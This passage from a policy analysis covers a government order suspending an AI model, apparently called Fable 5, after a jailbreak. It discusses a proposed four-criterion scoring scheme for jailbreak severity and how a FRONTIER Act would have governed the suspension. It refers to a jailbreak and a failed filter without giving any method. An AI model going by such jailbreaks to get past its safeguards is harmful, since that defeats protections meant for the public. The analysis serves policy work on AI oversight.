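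Anthropic has since proposed a finer measure and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The companies intend the scores to guide their own responses, but a law could make a given score trigger a suspension.

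The total score would make a poor trigger. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A well-known trick that works on everything but adds nothing to existing tools would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A difficult, secret method that lets an expert attack one power grid might score only 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4. It would be better for a law to require a high score for added ability before considering the other criteria. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report added almost nothing, so it would not have met that first requirement.

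### The same facts under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have needed a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Help with a cyber weapon would have counted only if that help wasn't publicly available, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it was. He could have argued that the failure of one filter made a worse failure likely. That might have been enough for a provisional order on June 12, but it would have been hard to defend at a hearing once the test results were available.

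The act might not have brought the model back sooner. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on June 13, the decision would have been due by July 13 and the provisional order would have lapsed by July 20. The restrictions in fact ended earlier, on June 30. But the act would have required Lutnick to explain in writing why he skipped advance notice, inform Congress within three days and state the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic would then have known whether to improve its filters or vet its customers. Lutnick could also have written a narrower order that left trusted security teams with access.

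The act might not have prevented the export-control order. Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, so he could have argued that the act's ban on using other laws didn't apply. Congress would have to close that gap for developers to be able to rely on the act's procedure.

The act also wouldn't have given OpenAI much protection against an informal request. The Secretary couldn't have used Section 8 to delay GPT-5.6 without a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but he could still have asked OpenAI to delay it. A law could require officials to publish any such request within a few days, so that competitors, customers and Congress would at least know about it.
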